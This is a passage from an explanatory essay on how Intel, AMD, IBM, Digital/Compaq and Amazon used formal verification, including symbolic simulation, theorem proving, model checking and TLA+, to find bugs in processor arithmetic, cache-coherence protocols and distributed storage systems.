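Here i + j = 54, and X and Y can be any whole numbers that fit. Each operand has a 1 with only zeros below it and fourteen zeros immediately above it. Multiplying them gives

XY × 2⁸⁴ + (X + Y) × 2⁶⁹ + 2⁵⁴.

Counting from zero, bit 54 of the product is always 1, and the fourteen bits above it and all the bits below it are 0. If the chip keeps the top 68 bits of a full-length product, bit 54 is the only 1 in the part it discards. The faulty circuit did not set the sticky bit correctly in these cases, and overlooking that 1 would make the result too small by one unit in its last place.

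Bentley puts the odds of hitting this condition with random operands at about one in 5 × 10²⁰. By the 3/N rule, a machine doing a billion random multiplications a second would need nearly 48,000 years to have a 95% chance of exposing the bug. Random testing on a finished chip would have had the same chance of exposing the division bug in less than four hours. As with that bug, the odds for real programs could be quite different, because long runs of zeros are much more common in real data than in random bits.

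Bentley writes that if either bug had escaped, Intel would have faced the prospect of another recall like that of 1994. For the multiplication bug, this seems exaggerated. The error was in the last place of the result, and only in a rounding mode that most programs never use, whereas the Pentium's divisions could go wrong in the fifth significant digit. It would most likely have affected people doing interval arithmetic, who round upper bounds up to guarantee that the true answer lies below them. A false carry in addition could have done far more damage.

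### Proving the multiplier correct

No single symbolic simulation could have checked the multiplier, because the decision diagrams for the middle bits of a product grow exponentially. Intel's team got around this by cutting the circuit at the partial products, which correspond to the rows that one adds up in long multiplication. Schubert describes four steps:

1. Symbolic trajectory evaluation shows that the circuit computes each partial product correctly from the operands.
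2. It then shows that the adders and the rounding logic turn the partial products into the right output bits.
3. Theorem proving establishes that these statements about bits imply the corresponding statements about numbers.
4. Theorem proving combines the statements about numbers to show that the output is the product of the operands, rounded as the arithmetic standard requires.

Because of the cut, no diagram has to express the finished product in terms of the original operands. A person still had to decide where to cut, and much of the work in these proofs went into such decisions. Schubert reports that the first proof that the memory unit clears cancelled instructions out of a set of registers took about 12 person-quarters, or three years of one person's work. Using a newer tool to move the proof to a derived chip took five person-quarters, and moving it to another took one and a half.

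Intel could also reuse the arithmetic proofs, so the count of 100 bugs understates their value. When Intel reran them on the first chip derived from the Pentium 4, it found another complex floating-point bug. By 2003 nobody had found a design error in any part of the Pentium 4 that the team had formally verified.

### The Core i7: proofs in place of tests

Intel had added proofs to a full programme of testing on the Pentium 4, but on the Core i7 it used them to replace most of the testing of the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out the calculations. The processor breaks every instruction into smaller steps called microinstructions, and the execution cluster handled more than 2,700 different ones, including arithmetic, address calculations and jumps.

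The standard way to test such a component is coverage-driven testing. Engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and generate random inputs, biased to reach as many of them as possible. They hope the inputs will also reach interesting situations they did not think of. Kaivola and colleagues call this method very powerful in practice, although it can't give certainty.

Because engineers also hope that tests will reach situations nobody has listed, proving part of a design correct saves almost no simulation. Even after proving that addition works, they still need to run many additions, because these may expose unlisted problems elsewhere. Such a proof also tends to look like a poor investment, because the tests find most of the bugs first. Kaivola and colleagues concluded that formal verification would be worthwhile only if it covered everything that the tests were supposed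 to cover.

During the first half of the project, Intel decided to wind down testing of the execution cluster. Testers still checked its basic functions early on and did a moderate amount of stress testing, but Intel dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster. Intel continued to simulate the whole chip.

Most microinstructions take a fixed number of cycles, which suits symbolic simulation. Bar Kama and Kaivola illustrate the method with an eight-bit OR operation that takes two cycles on a simplified circuit.

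1. In the cycle when the operation starts, the engineer sets the control signals to the code for an eight-bit OR.
2. In the same cycle, the wires for the operands carry variables, a₀ to a₁₅ and b₀ to b₁₅.
3. In all other cycles, these signals have the value X, meaning "unknown".
4. Two cycles later, the simulator gives the result as a formula. The low eight bits should be "a₀ or b₀" up to "a₇ or b₇", and the high eight bits should be 0.

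This one run covers all possible operands and, because of the X's, everything else the circuit might have been doing. If the result contains no X, it can't depend on earlier or later operations.

The Core i7 team did this for every microinstruction on every port through which the processor could issue it, and compared each result with a formal specification. This was enough for most microinstructions. The team had to split the operands into cases for addition, and verify the calculation in stages for multiplication and division.

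Starting from an unknown state, however, means that the simulation includes states the real chip can never enter, and the circuit may give wrong answers in those states. The team therefore had to state which internal conditions always hold and prove them as invariants. The overall invariant had about 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues attribute this to power saving: the chip stops the clock in idle circuits, so old values stay there instead of being flushed out on the next cycle.

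The proofs also relied on assumptions about how the rest of the processor would behave. The team turned all of these into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole chip, which exposed many assumptions that needed correcting. Testing complements proof in this way because even a modest number of tests may reveal a false assumption, and a proof can't verify the assumptions it relies on.

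The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on the team at any time. Kaivola and colleagues say that this was comparable to the effort of a normal testing team for such a component, though perhaps slightly higher, and that rerunning the proofs used much less computer time than the usual simulations. These figures exclude the earlier work that produced the proofs, software and experience the team had inherited from several previous processors. A company starting from scratch would probably need much more effort.

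### What the Core i7 proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before it could sell the processor. Simulations of the whole chip had caught two others that the proofs had missed.

| Bug | Caught in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point store signalled an event incorrectly when it received negative infinity directly from an earlier operation | Manufactured chip | The specification allowed any value for that signal |
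| When two threads updated their 64-bit mode settings at once, both got the same setting | Manufactured chip | The team had not yet verified that logic |
| Certain loads across an address boundary produced the wrong kind of fault | Manufactured chip | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| Some underflows raised a precision flag incorrectly | Whole-chip simulation | The circuit and the specification both came from an earlier project and lacked the same design change |
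| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Whole-chip simulation | The team had not yet verified that logic |

The negative-infinity bug shows how easily a specification can be too weak. Engineers often mark an output as "don't care" when no program will use it in a given situation, so that designers can choose the cheapest circuit. Here the specification treated the condition for signalling the event as a "don't care" although it mattered. The checker would have accepted any behaviour for that signal, so verifying the store more thoroughly against the same specification could not have found the bug.

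The two-thread bug is the least troubling for the method. Each thread needs its own record of whether it is running 64-bit code, but when two updates arrived simultaneously, the circuit stored one of them for both threads and lost the other. A proof covers such rare coincidences, which random tests tend to miss, but the team was still working out how to verify this kind of control logic and had not reached it by tapeout.

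The wrong fault was harder to catch by checking the execution cluster alone. A processor has several kinds of fault for reporting bad memory accesses, and here it reported a general protection fault instead of a stack fault. The execution cluster and the memory cluster share the work of checking an access. The execution cluster followed their protocol correctly, but the protocol didn't produce the result required of the processor as a whole. Someone would have had to verify the protocol against the processor's published behaviour to find the bug.

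Kaivola and colleagues stress that no bug was missed because of a failure in their methodology. This is true of the mathematics, but it is a generous assessment, because three of the five missed bugs came from wrong specifications, and writing specifications was a large part of the work. They also say that an automatic comparison with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of those three. That model was a separate description of what each microinstruction should do, so coverage-driven testing might also have caught some of them.

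Even so, the execution cluster's three escaped bugs were the fewest of any cluster in the Core i7. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the execution cluster is best suited to symbolic simulation, and the memory cluster had been the largest source of hardware bugs on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4. But the main risk of giving up most tests of the execution cluster had been a loss of quality, and the result is good evidence that this did not happen.

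### AMD's proofs in ACL2

AMD relied more on theorem proving. Its K5 processor, a rival to the Pentium, began a division by approximating the reciprocal of the divisor, rather than looking up the digits of the quotient in a table. It used Newton–Raphson iteration, which replaces an approximation x to 1/d with x(2 − dx). Each step squares the difference between dx and 1. For d = 1.5 and a first guess of 0.7, dx is 1.05. The next approximation is 0.665, which makes dx 0.9975, and the one after that is 0.6666625, which makes dx 0.99999375. The K5 performed two such steps, used the reciprocal to compute four pieces of the quotient, and added the pieces.

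Tom Lynch, who designed the AMD5k86's division algorithm, worked with Matt Kaufmann and J Moore to prove it correct in ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp. *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* states that for any two extended-precision numbers p and d, where d is not zero, the algorithm returns p/d, correctly rounded in the chosen mode to any precision up to 64 bits. The three also proved that every intermediate result fits in the space available for it. The algorithm ran as a small program on the chip's existing circuits for addition and multiplication, and the proof assumed that those circuits were correct.

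AMD's next design, the K7, had dedicated circuits for division and square root, so a proof had to go down to the level of bits. Because the arithmetic standard is about numbers and a circuit description is about rows of 0s and 1s, Russinoff (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, treated each row of bits as the whole number it represents in binary. Bit k of x is then the remainder when one divides x by 2^k, drops the fraction, and divides by 2. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. To find bit 2, one divides 13 by 4 and drops the fraction to get 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 2. Russinoff defined shifting, joining and the logical operations in similar terms, so ACL2 could use ordinary arithmetic in proofs about a circuit.

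The standard requires a processor to behave as if it had computed the exact result and then rounded it. If rnd stands for rounding in a given mode to a given precision, a multiplier must return rnd(a × b) and a divider rnd(a/b). Square roots needed more care because ACL2 had rational numbers but no irrational ones, so Russinoff could not write down √2. He instead proved that whenever ℓ² ≤ b ≤ h², the circuit's answer lies between rnd(ℓ) and rnd(h).

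This condition determines the answer. The square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2, and the square of 1.4143 is slightly more. Both numbers round to 1.414 at three decimal places, so a circuit that satisfies the condition must return 1.414 for the square root of 2. For any irrational root, there are rational numbers ℓ and h close enough to it that they round to the same value. If the root is rational, ℓ and h can both equal it.

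The proof took about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, in addition to a library from the K5 work. Russinoff's first attempts at it revealed two design flaws that some 80 million test vectors had missed. If those tests were random, they could rule out only failure rates above about one in 27 million, so the flaws may have been much more common than the Pentium 4's multiplication bug.

Russinoff's proof had a limit that Intel's gate-level checks did not. It treated whole-number addition and multiplication as basic operations of the hardware, so it would not have covered a false carry inside an adder, like the one in the Pentium 4. It also applied to a description of the hardware that he derived from a C program used for early testing. He was wary of asking people to trust a result just because a computer had accepted it, so he also published the argument in ordinary mathematical notation. This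 was sensible, because it lets readers check the meaning of the theorem as well as its proof.

### IBM and the POWER7

IBM spread its efforts over more kinds of logic and proved less about each chip as a whole. *Integrating FV Into Main-Stream Verification* (Baumgartner, 2006) describes model checking from the POWER3 to the POWER6 as a complement to simulation. The formal team was much smaller than the simulation team. It concentrated on the most complex parts and those hardest to test, and also helped when bugs turned up late. Many project teams estimated that its work had saved them a round of chip manufacturing.

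Verifying an entire processor was infeasible. The POWER4 had 1.5 million lines of hardware description, and a search with decision diagrams tended to run out of memory beyond a few hundred state variables. The descriptions were also harder to reason about than necessary, because IBM's methods required them to match the physical circuit register by register. One floating-point unit took 15,000 lines to describe, while a reference model of what it was meant to compute took only 500.

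After analyzing the bugs in its earlier projects, IBM decided to use formal verification much more widely on the POWER7, an eight-core processor. Paruthi (2010), in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, reports that the work found hundreds of bugs, many of them extremely difficult to find by traditional methods. He gives no total for the POWER7's bugs and no count of those that escaped, so it's impossible to say what share the formal methods found or how much they improved the finished chip.

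By his account, a separate group of specialists planned and carried out the proofs before the POWER7. On the POWER7, the teams responsible for each unit decided what they needed, and designers often ran the checker on their own code before handing it to the testers. They applied it to arithmetic, error-correcting codes, the logic that decides which data a cache should discard, and the circuits that decide which of several requests goes first. IBM relied heavily, or even exclusively, on formal verification for some of these.

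IBM also used sequential equivalence checking extensively. When a designer rearranges a circuit to save power, for example, without intending to change what it does, the checker tries to prove that the old and new versions always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If they can differ, it produces a short sequence of inputs that shows how. The old circuit serves as the specification, so engineers don't have to write one, which is the hardest part of most formal work. But any mistake in the old circuit then becomes part of the specification. Specifications that don't come from an old circuit can also be wrong, as when Intel's engineers copied an outdated one into the Core i7 project.

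Formal verification was valuable even after bugs had reached manufactured chips. When a POWER7 chip failed in the laboratory, the failure usually depended on many events coinciding, which engineers found hard to reproduce in a simulation of the whole chip. Once they knew roughly which block was responsible, they could describe the failure as a property of that block and use the checker to find a sequence of events that produced it. They then used the checker to prove that their repair worked.

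### From wrong results to leaked data

By 2021, Intel had routinely used formal verification on execution clusters in almost all of its Core projects for two decades. Bar Kama and Kaivola report that it had formally verified the calculations of every Core execution cluster since 2005, and most of the arithmetic units in its Atom processors and graphics chips. A typical cluster by then had over 5,000 microinstructions, nearly twice as many as the Core i7's.

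For other parts of a processor, engineers often accepted less than a full proof. *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77 and its Successor CPU* describes work on the unit of an Arm processor that fetches instructions and predicts branches. The engineers knew from the start that the design was too complex for full proofs, but they used formal tools alongside simulation to find bugs sooner and to catch the critical ones before the first delivery to customers.

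Intel's existing proofs found an unplanned use after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in 2018. These two kinds of attack let a program infer secret data from side effects inside a processor. Bar Kama and Kaivola used the proofs to check whether a microinstruction could ever return data that belonged to an earlier one, by testing whether each microinstruction's result depended only on its own operands.

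For a fully specified operation, a proof of correctness rules out leaks of data from earlier operations. Many operations are only partly specified, however, and a "don't care" output can contain anything, including someone else's data. The power-saving circuits make leaks more likely because the operands of one operation can remain in a unit until the next operation arrives. Symbolic simulation is well suited to finding these leaks because each variable's name identifies where and when it entered the circuit. If a variable from an earlier operation appears in the formula for a later result, the engineer can see where the data came from.

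With moderate extra work, they proved that large classes of microinstructions did not leak data in this way. They also found several that did, in a cluster whose arithmetic Intel had been verifying for years.

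## Cache-coherence protocols and errors in the order of events

Arithmetic errors depend on the operands, but in a computer with several processors, a result can also be wrong because of the order in which the processors act, as when both bank clients read a balance of 100 before either writes. Computer makers faced this problem in the hardware that keeps the processors' copies of memory consistent, and they were using model checking to check it before Nicely noticed errors in his calculations.

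### Private copies of shared memory

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory of its own, called a cache. If two processors have copies of the same data and one changes its copy, the other goes out of date. As Lampson (1994) explains in *Implementing Coherent Memory*, programmers know how to write programs for a memory in which every write is immediately visible to all processors, but a processor works fastest when it uses only its own cache.

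A cache-coherence protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages that keeps most of the speed of private caches while protecting programs from outdated data. It deals with memory in blocks called cache lines. In Futurebus+, a standard for connecting processors and memory, a processor's cache has each line in one of four states:

- invalid: the cache has no usable copy;
- shared-unmodified: the processor can read the line, but other caches may have it too;
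- exclusive-unmodified: no other cache has the line, and the copy matches main memory;
- exclusive-modified: no other cache has the line, and main memory is out of date.

Every cache monitors all the traffic on its bus, which engineers call snooping. Before a processor writes to a shared copy, it must announce the write on the bus so that the other caches discard their copies. If its copy is exclusive, it can write immediately without an announcement, because no other cache should have a copy.

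### The Futurebus+ standard

The engineering association IEEE proposed Futurebus+ in 1991 as a standard independent of any one manufacturer's processors. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (1993), in *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol*, checked the standard's coherence rules with the symbolic model checker SMV.

One error involved split requests. To avoid tying up the bus while a slow component fetches data, the standard allowed the component to end the transaction and send its answer in a later one. Poturalski (2005), in *Weryfikacja Futurebus+*, a set of slides on the original work, gives the steps by which two processors, P1 and P2, end up with conflicting copies. The amounts here are added for illustration:

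| Event | P1's cache | P2's cache | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | exclusive-unmodified, 100 | invalid | 100 |
| P2 asks for a copy to read, and memory splits the request | exclusive-unmodified, 100 | invalid | 100 |
| P1 writes 110 without using the bus | exclusive-modified, 110 | invalid | 100 |
| Memory answers P2's request | exclusive-modified, 110 | shared-unmodified, 100 | 100 |

P1 now has 110 and P2 has 100, and both copies are marked valid. The mistake was in the second row, where the rules let P1's cache stay in the exclusive state even though it had detected P2's request on the bus. The proposed repair made P1 switch to shared-unmodified as soon as it detected that memory had split the request, so P1 would then have to signal its write on the bus.

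The model was much simpler than a real bus. Each step was a complete bus transaction, and the memory had a single line containing a single bit. One bit is enough to reveal a conflict between copies, because the protocol handles all data alike. The checker chose arbitrarily which component used the bus next. Campos, Clarke and Minea (1997), in *Symbolic techniques for formally verifying industrial systems*, list the main properties:

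1. If one cache has the only valid copy of a line, no other cache has a readable copy.
2. If two caches have readable copies, the copies agree.
3. If memory is up to date, every readable copy agrees with it.
4. From every reachable state, each cache can still obtain the line for reading and for writing.

The trace violates the first two. The fourth requires only that some continuation leads to access, which is weaker than guaranteeing access. A design that could deny one processor access forever might still satisfy the fourth.

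The checker also found a deadlock in a system of several buses connected by bridges. Writing the model had already exposed gaps in the standard. Its prose did not cover every scenario, and neither the prose nor the more formal part, a set of flags with rules for setting and clearing them, properly explained how the bridges should work. The largest configuration the researchers checked had three buses, eight processors and over 10³⁰ states. According to Poturalski, SMV needed only about 150,000 diagram nodes for it.

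Even so, the check missed an error that Pnueli and Shahar found while trying to prove the same properties from invariants (*A Platform for Combining Deductive with Algorithmic Verification*). The error requires three processors that share a line on one bus, and a bridge that represents the memory beyond that bus. P1 sends a request for P2 and P3 to discard their copies, and both postpone their responses. When P2 responds, the bridge wrongly records that P1 has the only copy, although P3 still has one. P3's response then triggers an error signal because the bridge is no longer expecting it.

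This takes far fewer than eight processors. Pnueli and Shahar think the earlier researchers had most likely not tried this arrangement. A count of 10³⁰ states is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly someone has checked a standard that permits many layouts.

Campos and colleagues believed that this was the first time formal methods had found nontrivial errors in a proposed IEEE standard. Clarke (1994) makes the same claim in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, qualified with "apparently". The work was not the first industrial use of model checking, however. McMillan (2001) says in *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* that coherence protocols were perhaps the method's earliest commercial application, and cites work he published with Schwalbe in 1991 on the Gigamax multiprocessor. Industrial model checking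 therefore did not begin as a response to the Pentium bug.

### SCI: errors that needed only two processors

Snooping works only if every cache can monitor all the traffic. In larger machines, the protocol has to keep a record of which caches have each line. The Scalable Coherent Interface (SCI), a 1992 IEEE standard, kept this record in a linked list spread across the machine. Memory pointed to the first cache with a copy, and each cache stored pointers to its neighbours on the list. Joining or leaving the list took several messages, and other processors could act between any two messages.

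SCI's designers had defined the protocol in the programming language C and debugged it by running simulations of that program. Stern and Dill, in *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol*, translated a reduced version of the protocol, which the standard called the "typical set", into the language of Murphi, a model checker from Stanford that lists states one by one. The model and its properties took up 3,700 lines. They found three kinds of error:

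- The typical set lacked pieces of code that the full protocol contained.
- Some variables had no initial value. The simulations had presumably worked because the compiler set them to zero, which a circuit might not do.
- The logic of the protocol itself was wrong in two places.

One of the logical errors took eight steps. Processor 1 begins to flush a line, which means removing it from every cache, and processor 2 begins to write to the same line. Both request the line from memory. Memory responds to processor 2 first, so processor 2 completes its write and has a modified copy. Memory then responds to processor 1, which requests the data from processor 2's cache and receives it. When processor 1 resumes its flush, the line is in a state that the flush procedure doesn't allow for.

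All the errors appeared with two processors, one cache line in each and one memory address. Murphi found them within minutes, after examining a few thousand states. The errors all triggered checks copied from the C program that the designers had been running in their simulations, while none of the invariants that Stern and Dill had added failed. Since the simulations had the same checks available and still missed the errors, this is unusually clear evidence, at least for the logical errors, that exhaustive search made the difference.

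Stern and Dill's largest run, with three processors, covered 5.8 million states in 6.4 hours and found nothing new. Still, two processors are not always enough to test a coherence protocol. A protocol from Sun Microsystems had an error that only a larger model could reveal.

### S3.mp: an error that needed four

S3.mp was a research project at Sun Microsystems that joined workstations into one shared-memory machine. It also kept lists of caches, but with pointers in only one direction, and its network could deliver messages out of order. In *Verifying Distributed Directory-based Cache Coherence Protocols*, Pong, Nowatzyk and colleagues first used Murphi to check a system with one home node, which holds the main-memory copy of the data, and two remote nodes. They quickly found many design errors.

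A check of cache-line ownership alone would have missed one of the reported errors. Node P0 sends its modified data back to memory, but the message is slow. Meanwhile, P1 obtains the line, changes it and sends back its own version. If P1's message arrives first, P0's older data then overwrites P1's newer data. The line never has more than one owner, so the checker could catch the error only because the model recorded which values were out of date.

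A further error appeared only with at least four nodes: the home node, P0, P1 and P2.

1. P0 has the only copy and sends it back to the home node. P1 and P2 both ask the home node for a copy to read.
2. The home node handles P1's request first. It puts P1 on the list and asks P0 to forward the data.
3. P0 sends the data to P1 and discards its own copy. The returned data reaches the home node, which updates memory and unlocks the line, although P1 is still waiting.
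4. The home node sends P2 a copy from memory and puts P2 at the head of the list, in front of P1.
5. An old request to discard a copy arrives. This is supposed to be harmless and merely reverses the list, so that P1 now has to point to P2.
6. P0's data finally reaches P1, marked as an exclusive copy. P1 therefore clears its pointer, and P2 drops off the list.

P2 still has a readable copy, but the next processor to write will have no record that this copy must be discarded. Intensive simulation had missed this error. The complete search with three nodes had also missed it, because with only one reader the list has no second entry to lose.

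The three-node search was still useful, and Pong and colleagues relied on small models where they could argue that extra nodes would not matter. For example, the home node sometimes has to recall a line from a remote owner. A line never has more than one owner, and the home node finishes each transaction on a line before starting the next, so they reasoned that extra nodes could not create a new kind of recall. They checked recalls with three processors and left them out of larger models. They had no such argument for the lists, which can take many more shapes with each added node. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani had similarly justified their two-client models of file caches from the form of the property. Finding no further errors at the next size up is much weaker evidence that a small model is enough than an argument of this kind.

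Adding nodes soon became impractical. Pong and colleagues wrote a second checker that tracked the nodes on a list individually and grouped the others together. It needed 0.03 megabytes of memory when at most two nodes could share a line, 28 for three and 352 for four. With five, it used up the machine's 500 megabytes before finishing.

McMillan later proved coherence for any number of processors in FLASH, a Stanford multiprocessor. He first checked a system of three, which exposed several mistakes in his translation of the model. For the general proof, he kept only the node whose data he was checking and the node that had written most recently, and replaced the others with a stand-in that could do almost anything. The checker then reported false errors, such as the stand-in sending corrupt data to memory. He eliminated these either by modelling another node individually or by proving that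 the behaviour was impossible. His proof was at least ten times shorter than an earlier proof of the same protocol in PVS.

### The Alpha processors at Digital and Compaq

Pong and colleagues had followed one memory location at a time. Programs also depend on the order in which writes to different locations become visible, and Pong and colleagues knew of no formal method for checking this. The rules for this order are called a memory model. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, which Compaq later acquired, took on both the protocol and the memory model for a multiprocessor based on the Alpha 21264. They then worked with engineers on its successor, the 21364. Akhiani, Doligez and colleagues (1999), in *TLA+ Verification of Cache-Coherence Protocols*, compare the two projects:

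| | Alpha 21264 | Alpha 21364 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Autumn 1996, about two years into the design | Spring 1998, earlier in the design |
| Who wrote the specification | Three researchers | Mostly one junior engineer |
| Length of the specification | About 1,900 lines | About 1,800 lines |
| Main method | Proof by hand | Model checking with TLC |
| Design errors found by February 1999 | One in the protocol, one in the memory model | Two |

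The 21264's protocol was the most complicated that any of the researchers had ever heard of. It was described in about 20 documents, which made a stack eight centimetres high and sometimes used different names for the same thing. To make the protocol's more than 60 kinds of message manageable, the researchers treated each message as a combination of simpler units they called quarks, of which there were 15 kinds in total. They later overheard the designers using the idea. The researchers took three months to write the specification.

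A complete proof was not feasible. For a simplified version of the protocol, the researchers tried to show that the order of reads and writes had no cycles, meaning that no operation had to come before itself. They found a behaviour that the Alpha's official memory model prohibited. Digital decided that the model was wrong and changed it.

For the detailed protocol, the researchers wrote about 1,000 lines of conditions that should always hold and set out to prove the two parts most likely to expose an error. The proof of one part ran to 2,000 lines. They stopped halfway through the other because they no longer expected to find much. After seven person-months, this work had revealed one bug, a wrong entry in a table that was easy to correct. The simplest way to trigger it required four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. The whole project took over two person-years.

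Akhiani and colleagues were surprised that so much work found only an error in one table entry. They credit the designers' skill and their own late start. They also believe that only a proof could have found the bug, since any realistic model containing it would have had too many states. Later work on the 21364 gives this some support, because TLC could handle only models with one cache line and two or three processors. A search of that size would have missed the 21264's bug, just as the three-node search missed the broken list in S3.mp. Akhiani and colleagues concede that someone might build a small model specifically to reproduce the bug, but that person would have to know about it already.

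The work on the 21264 convinced the researchers that they needed a model checker. Existing ones, such as SMV and Murphi, had input languages too primitive for their specification, so Yuan Yu and his colleagues started building TLC in February 1998. By the end of the year it could check the 21364 specification without rewriting. The models had 6 to 12 million reachable states, and a complete run took between three days and a week. TLC therefore checked roughly 20 states a second, while Murphi had checked about 250 a second on SCI. The protocols and computers were different, but the expressiveness of TLA+ clearly made checking slower.

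Once the simplest mistakes were gone, the team found about 66 errors in successive versions of the specification, about 90% of them with TLC. Thirty-seven were typing errors and other small slips. In 11 cases the specification sent the wrong message or set the wrong state, and in 14 it omitted a case or was too strict. The work directly revealed only one design error, an inconsistency between the documents describing two components. Most of the effort therefore went into correcting the specification rather than the processor. The engineer had been reluctant to bother the designers with questions, and Akhiani and colleagues think the designers should have written the specification themselves.

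The engineers found the other design error in the 21364 through an unplanned use of TLC. They converted its error traces into inputs for their simulator of the chip's register-transfer description. An error in the specification might not exist in the circuit, but the traces led to unusual combinations of events that random tests rarely reached and that would have taken engineers a long time to set up by hand. One of these simulations exposed the design error.

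The engineers also added checks from the specification to the simulator. In TLA+, the description of each step must state which variables the step leaves unchanged, and these statements became the checks. The engineers planned to use TLC to generate random traces as well. These traces would obey the protocol, so the simulator would waste less time on message sequences that could never occur.

Compaq had not released either machine when Akhiani and colleagues wrote their account, and almost everything about the designs was confidential. They therefore could not describe the errors in enough detail for outsiders to judge their severity.

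### From processors to servers

Little in the 21364 specification was specific to hardware, and it omitted clock cycles. A step was receiving one message or sending one or more, a queue was a mathematical sequence, and the network was a collection of sets of messages in transit. An engineer could describe a group of servers with copies of a customer's data in much the same terms. Lamport had designed TLA+ for concurrent systems like these, and after the Alpha projects it also had a model checker that had worked on an industrial design. Amazon's engineers later used both the language and the model checker on their storage and database services.

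The projects also showed that people outside research could use the language. The 21364 engineers had about eight hours of in-person teaching, some examples to read and corrections by email. The processor's designers at first refused to make the specification part of the official documentation because they did not think it was worth learning to read. They became willing to learn after seeing the first report of errors that TLC had found.

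Stern and Dill assumed a reliable network, and Pong and colleagues assumed that messages could arrive late or out of order but never disappear. These assumptions are reasonable inside one machine. In a data centre, servers crash and messages get lost, so a specification has to include these failures among the possible steps.

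## Amazon's use of TLA+ on DynamoDB and S3

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched its Simple Storage Service (S3) in 2006 to store other companies' data. By 2013 S3 regularly peaked at over 1.1 million requests a second, according to that year's AWS blog post *Amazon S3*. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every 15 minutes. In 2026 AWS reported more than 200 million requests a second, which cuts the interval to five seconds.

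Testers can't match the number of requests that a service as busy as S3 handles. Under the 3/N rule, it takes three billion requests without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion. A test cluster handling a thousand requests a second would need 35 days to run that many, while S3 at its 2013 peak handled them in 45 minutes. Tim Rath, who designed the replication in Amazon's database DynamoDB, wrote in a comment on Hamilton's *Challenges in Designing at Scale* that the bugs he had found could have stayed hidden for years in a smaller system, but that growth can expose such bugs in months or days.

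### From Chord to TLA+

Chris Newcombe, an engineer at AWS, was unhappy with the quality of several distributed systems that he had designed or reviewed. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues recall in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014) that people considered these systems very successful, yet bugs persisted. The systems used assertions (checks in the running code that report when an expected condition is false) and mechanisms for limiting the damage, but neither can recover data that a bug has already destroyed.

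Newcombe did not consider formal methods at first because of their reputation for suiting only tiny problems. Pamela Zave's analysis of Chord changed his mind. Chord is a protocol from MIT that lets many computers share a table of data without a central server. Each member has a number, and the members form a ring in numerical order. Each keeps a pointer to the next member, called its successor, and a spare pointer to the member after that. Computers join and fail all the time, so the members regularly check and repair their pointers.

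Chord's designers had advertised the protocol's "provable correctness". In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, Zave described it in about 100 lines of Alloy, a language based on sets and relations, with a tool that checks every case up to a small size. She kept the designers' assumptions about failures and found that no published version of Chord was correct, because the ring could break in ways that the protocol would never repair.

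Her smallest example of a split ring begins with two members, 25 and 60.

1. Each member's successor is the other. In a ring of two, the member after next is oneself, so each member's spare pointer leads back to itself.
2. Member 31 joins between 25 and 60, and member 19 joins between 60 and 25. The ring now runs 25, 31, 60, 19 and back to 25, but 25 and 60 have not yet refreshed their spare pointers.
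3. Members 31 and 19 both fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 fall back on their spares. Each now points to itself, and neither has any way of finding the other.

Zave found the long traces by working backwards by hand from a broken state, then used Alloy to confirm each one. Alloy could handle networks of five to eight members, but it could only search runs of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample took 20. It is uncertain how much the flaws mattered in practice. David Wetherall, who wrote the journal's public review of her paper, pointed out that working systems may have other ways of dealing with a broken ring. Her result was still striking, because experts had designed Chord, published what they took to be a proof, and won an award for it. Zave reports in *How to Make Chord Correct* that a correct and equally efficient version followed only in 2017.

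Newcombe tried Alloy on a fairly complicated concurrent algorithm. He liked how Alloy describes a system as sequences of states, but he and his colleagues found no practical way to represent the data structures they needed, such as lists that change over time and hold records nested inside other records. He then came across a TLA+ specification in the appendix of a paper by Lamport on Paxos, a widely used algorithm that lets a group of servers agree on a value even if some crash.

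The Alpha cache-coherence work reassured him that TLA+ could handle industrial designs. The Alpha protocols did not have to survive failures, but other papers showed that TLA+ could also describe protocols that did. Finally, he wrote the same algorithm in TLA+ and Alloy. Both languages could handle it, but TLA+ was much more expressive, and several of Amazon's later specifications would have been infeasible in Alloy.

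### The parts of a TLA+ specification

A TLA+ specification describes every possible execution of a system as a sequence of states. Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, explains that two things define these sequences: an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps from one state to another. *TLA in Pictures* (2016) gives the standard form as a single formula:

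Init ∧ □[N]ᵥ ∧ L

The symbol ∧ means "and", and □ means "always". The formula is true of an execution if the first state satisfies Init, every step either is one that N allows or leaves the variables v unchanged, and the conditions in L hold.

N permits steps but doesn't require them, so a system that stops for no reason still satisfies the first two parts. The fairness conditions in L rule this out. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible forever must keep happening. Under strong fairness, a step that becomes possible infinitely often must happen infinitely often. A network link that repeatedly fails and recovers needs strong fairness, because delivering a message never stays possible permanently. Engineers can leave L out if they check only safety properties, and Lamport says they often do.

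Amazon's engineers modelled faults and other events in the environment as additional steps in N, including network errors and repairs, disk errors, crashes and restarts, the failure of whole data centres, and the actions of human operators. They also had to write down the design's assumptions, for example that a process keeps its local state as long as it has not restarted. The steps have no probabilities, so TLC examines a crash at the worst possible moment just as it examines an ordinary read.

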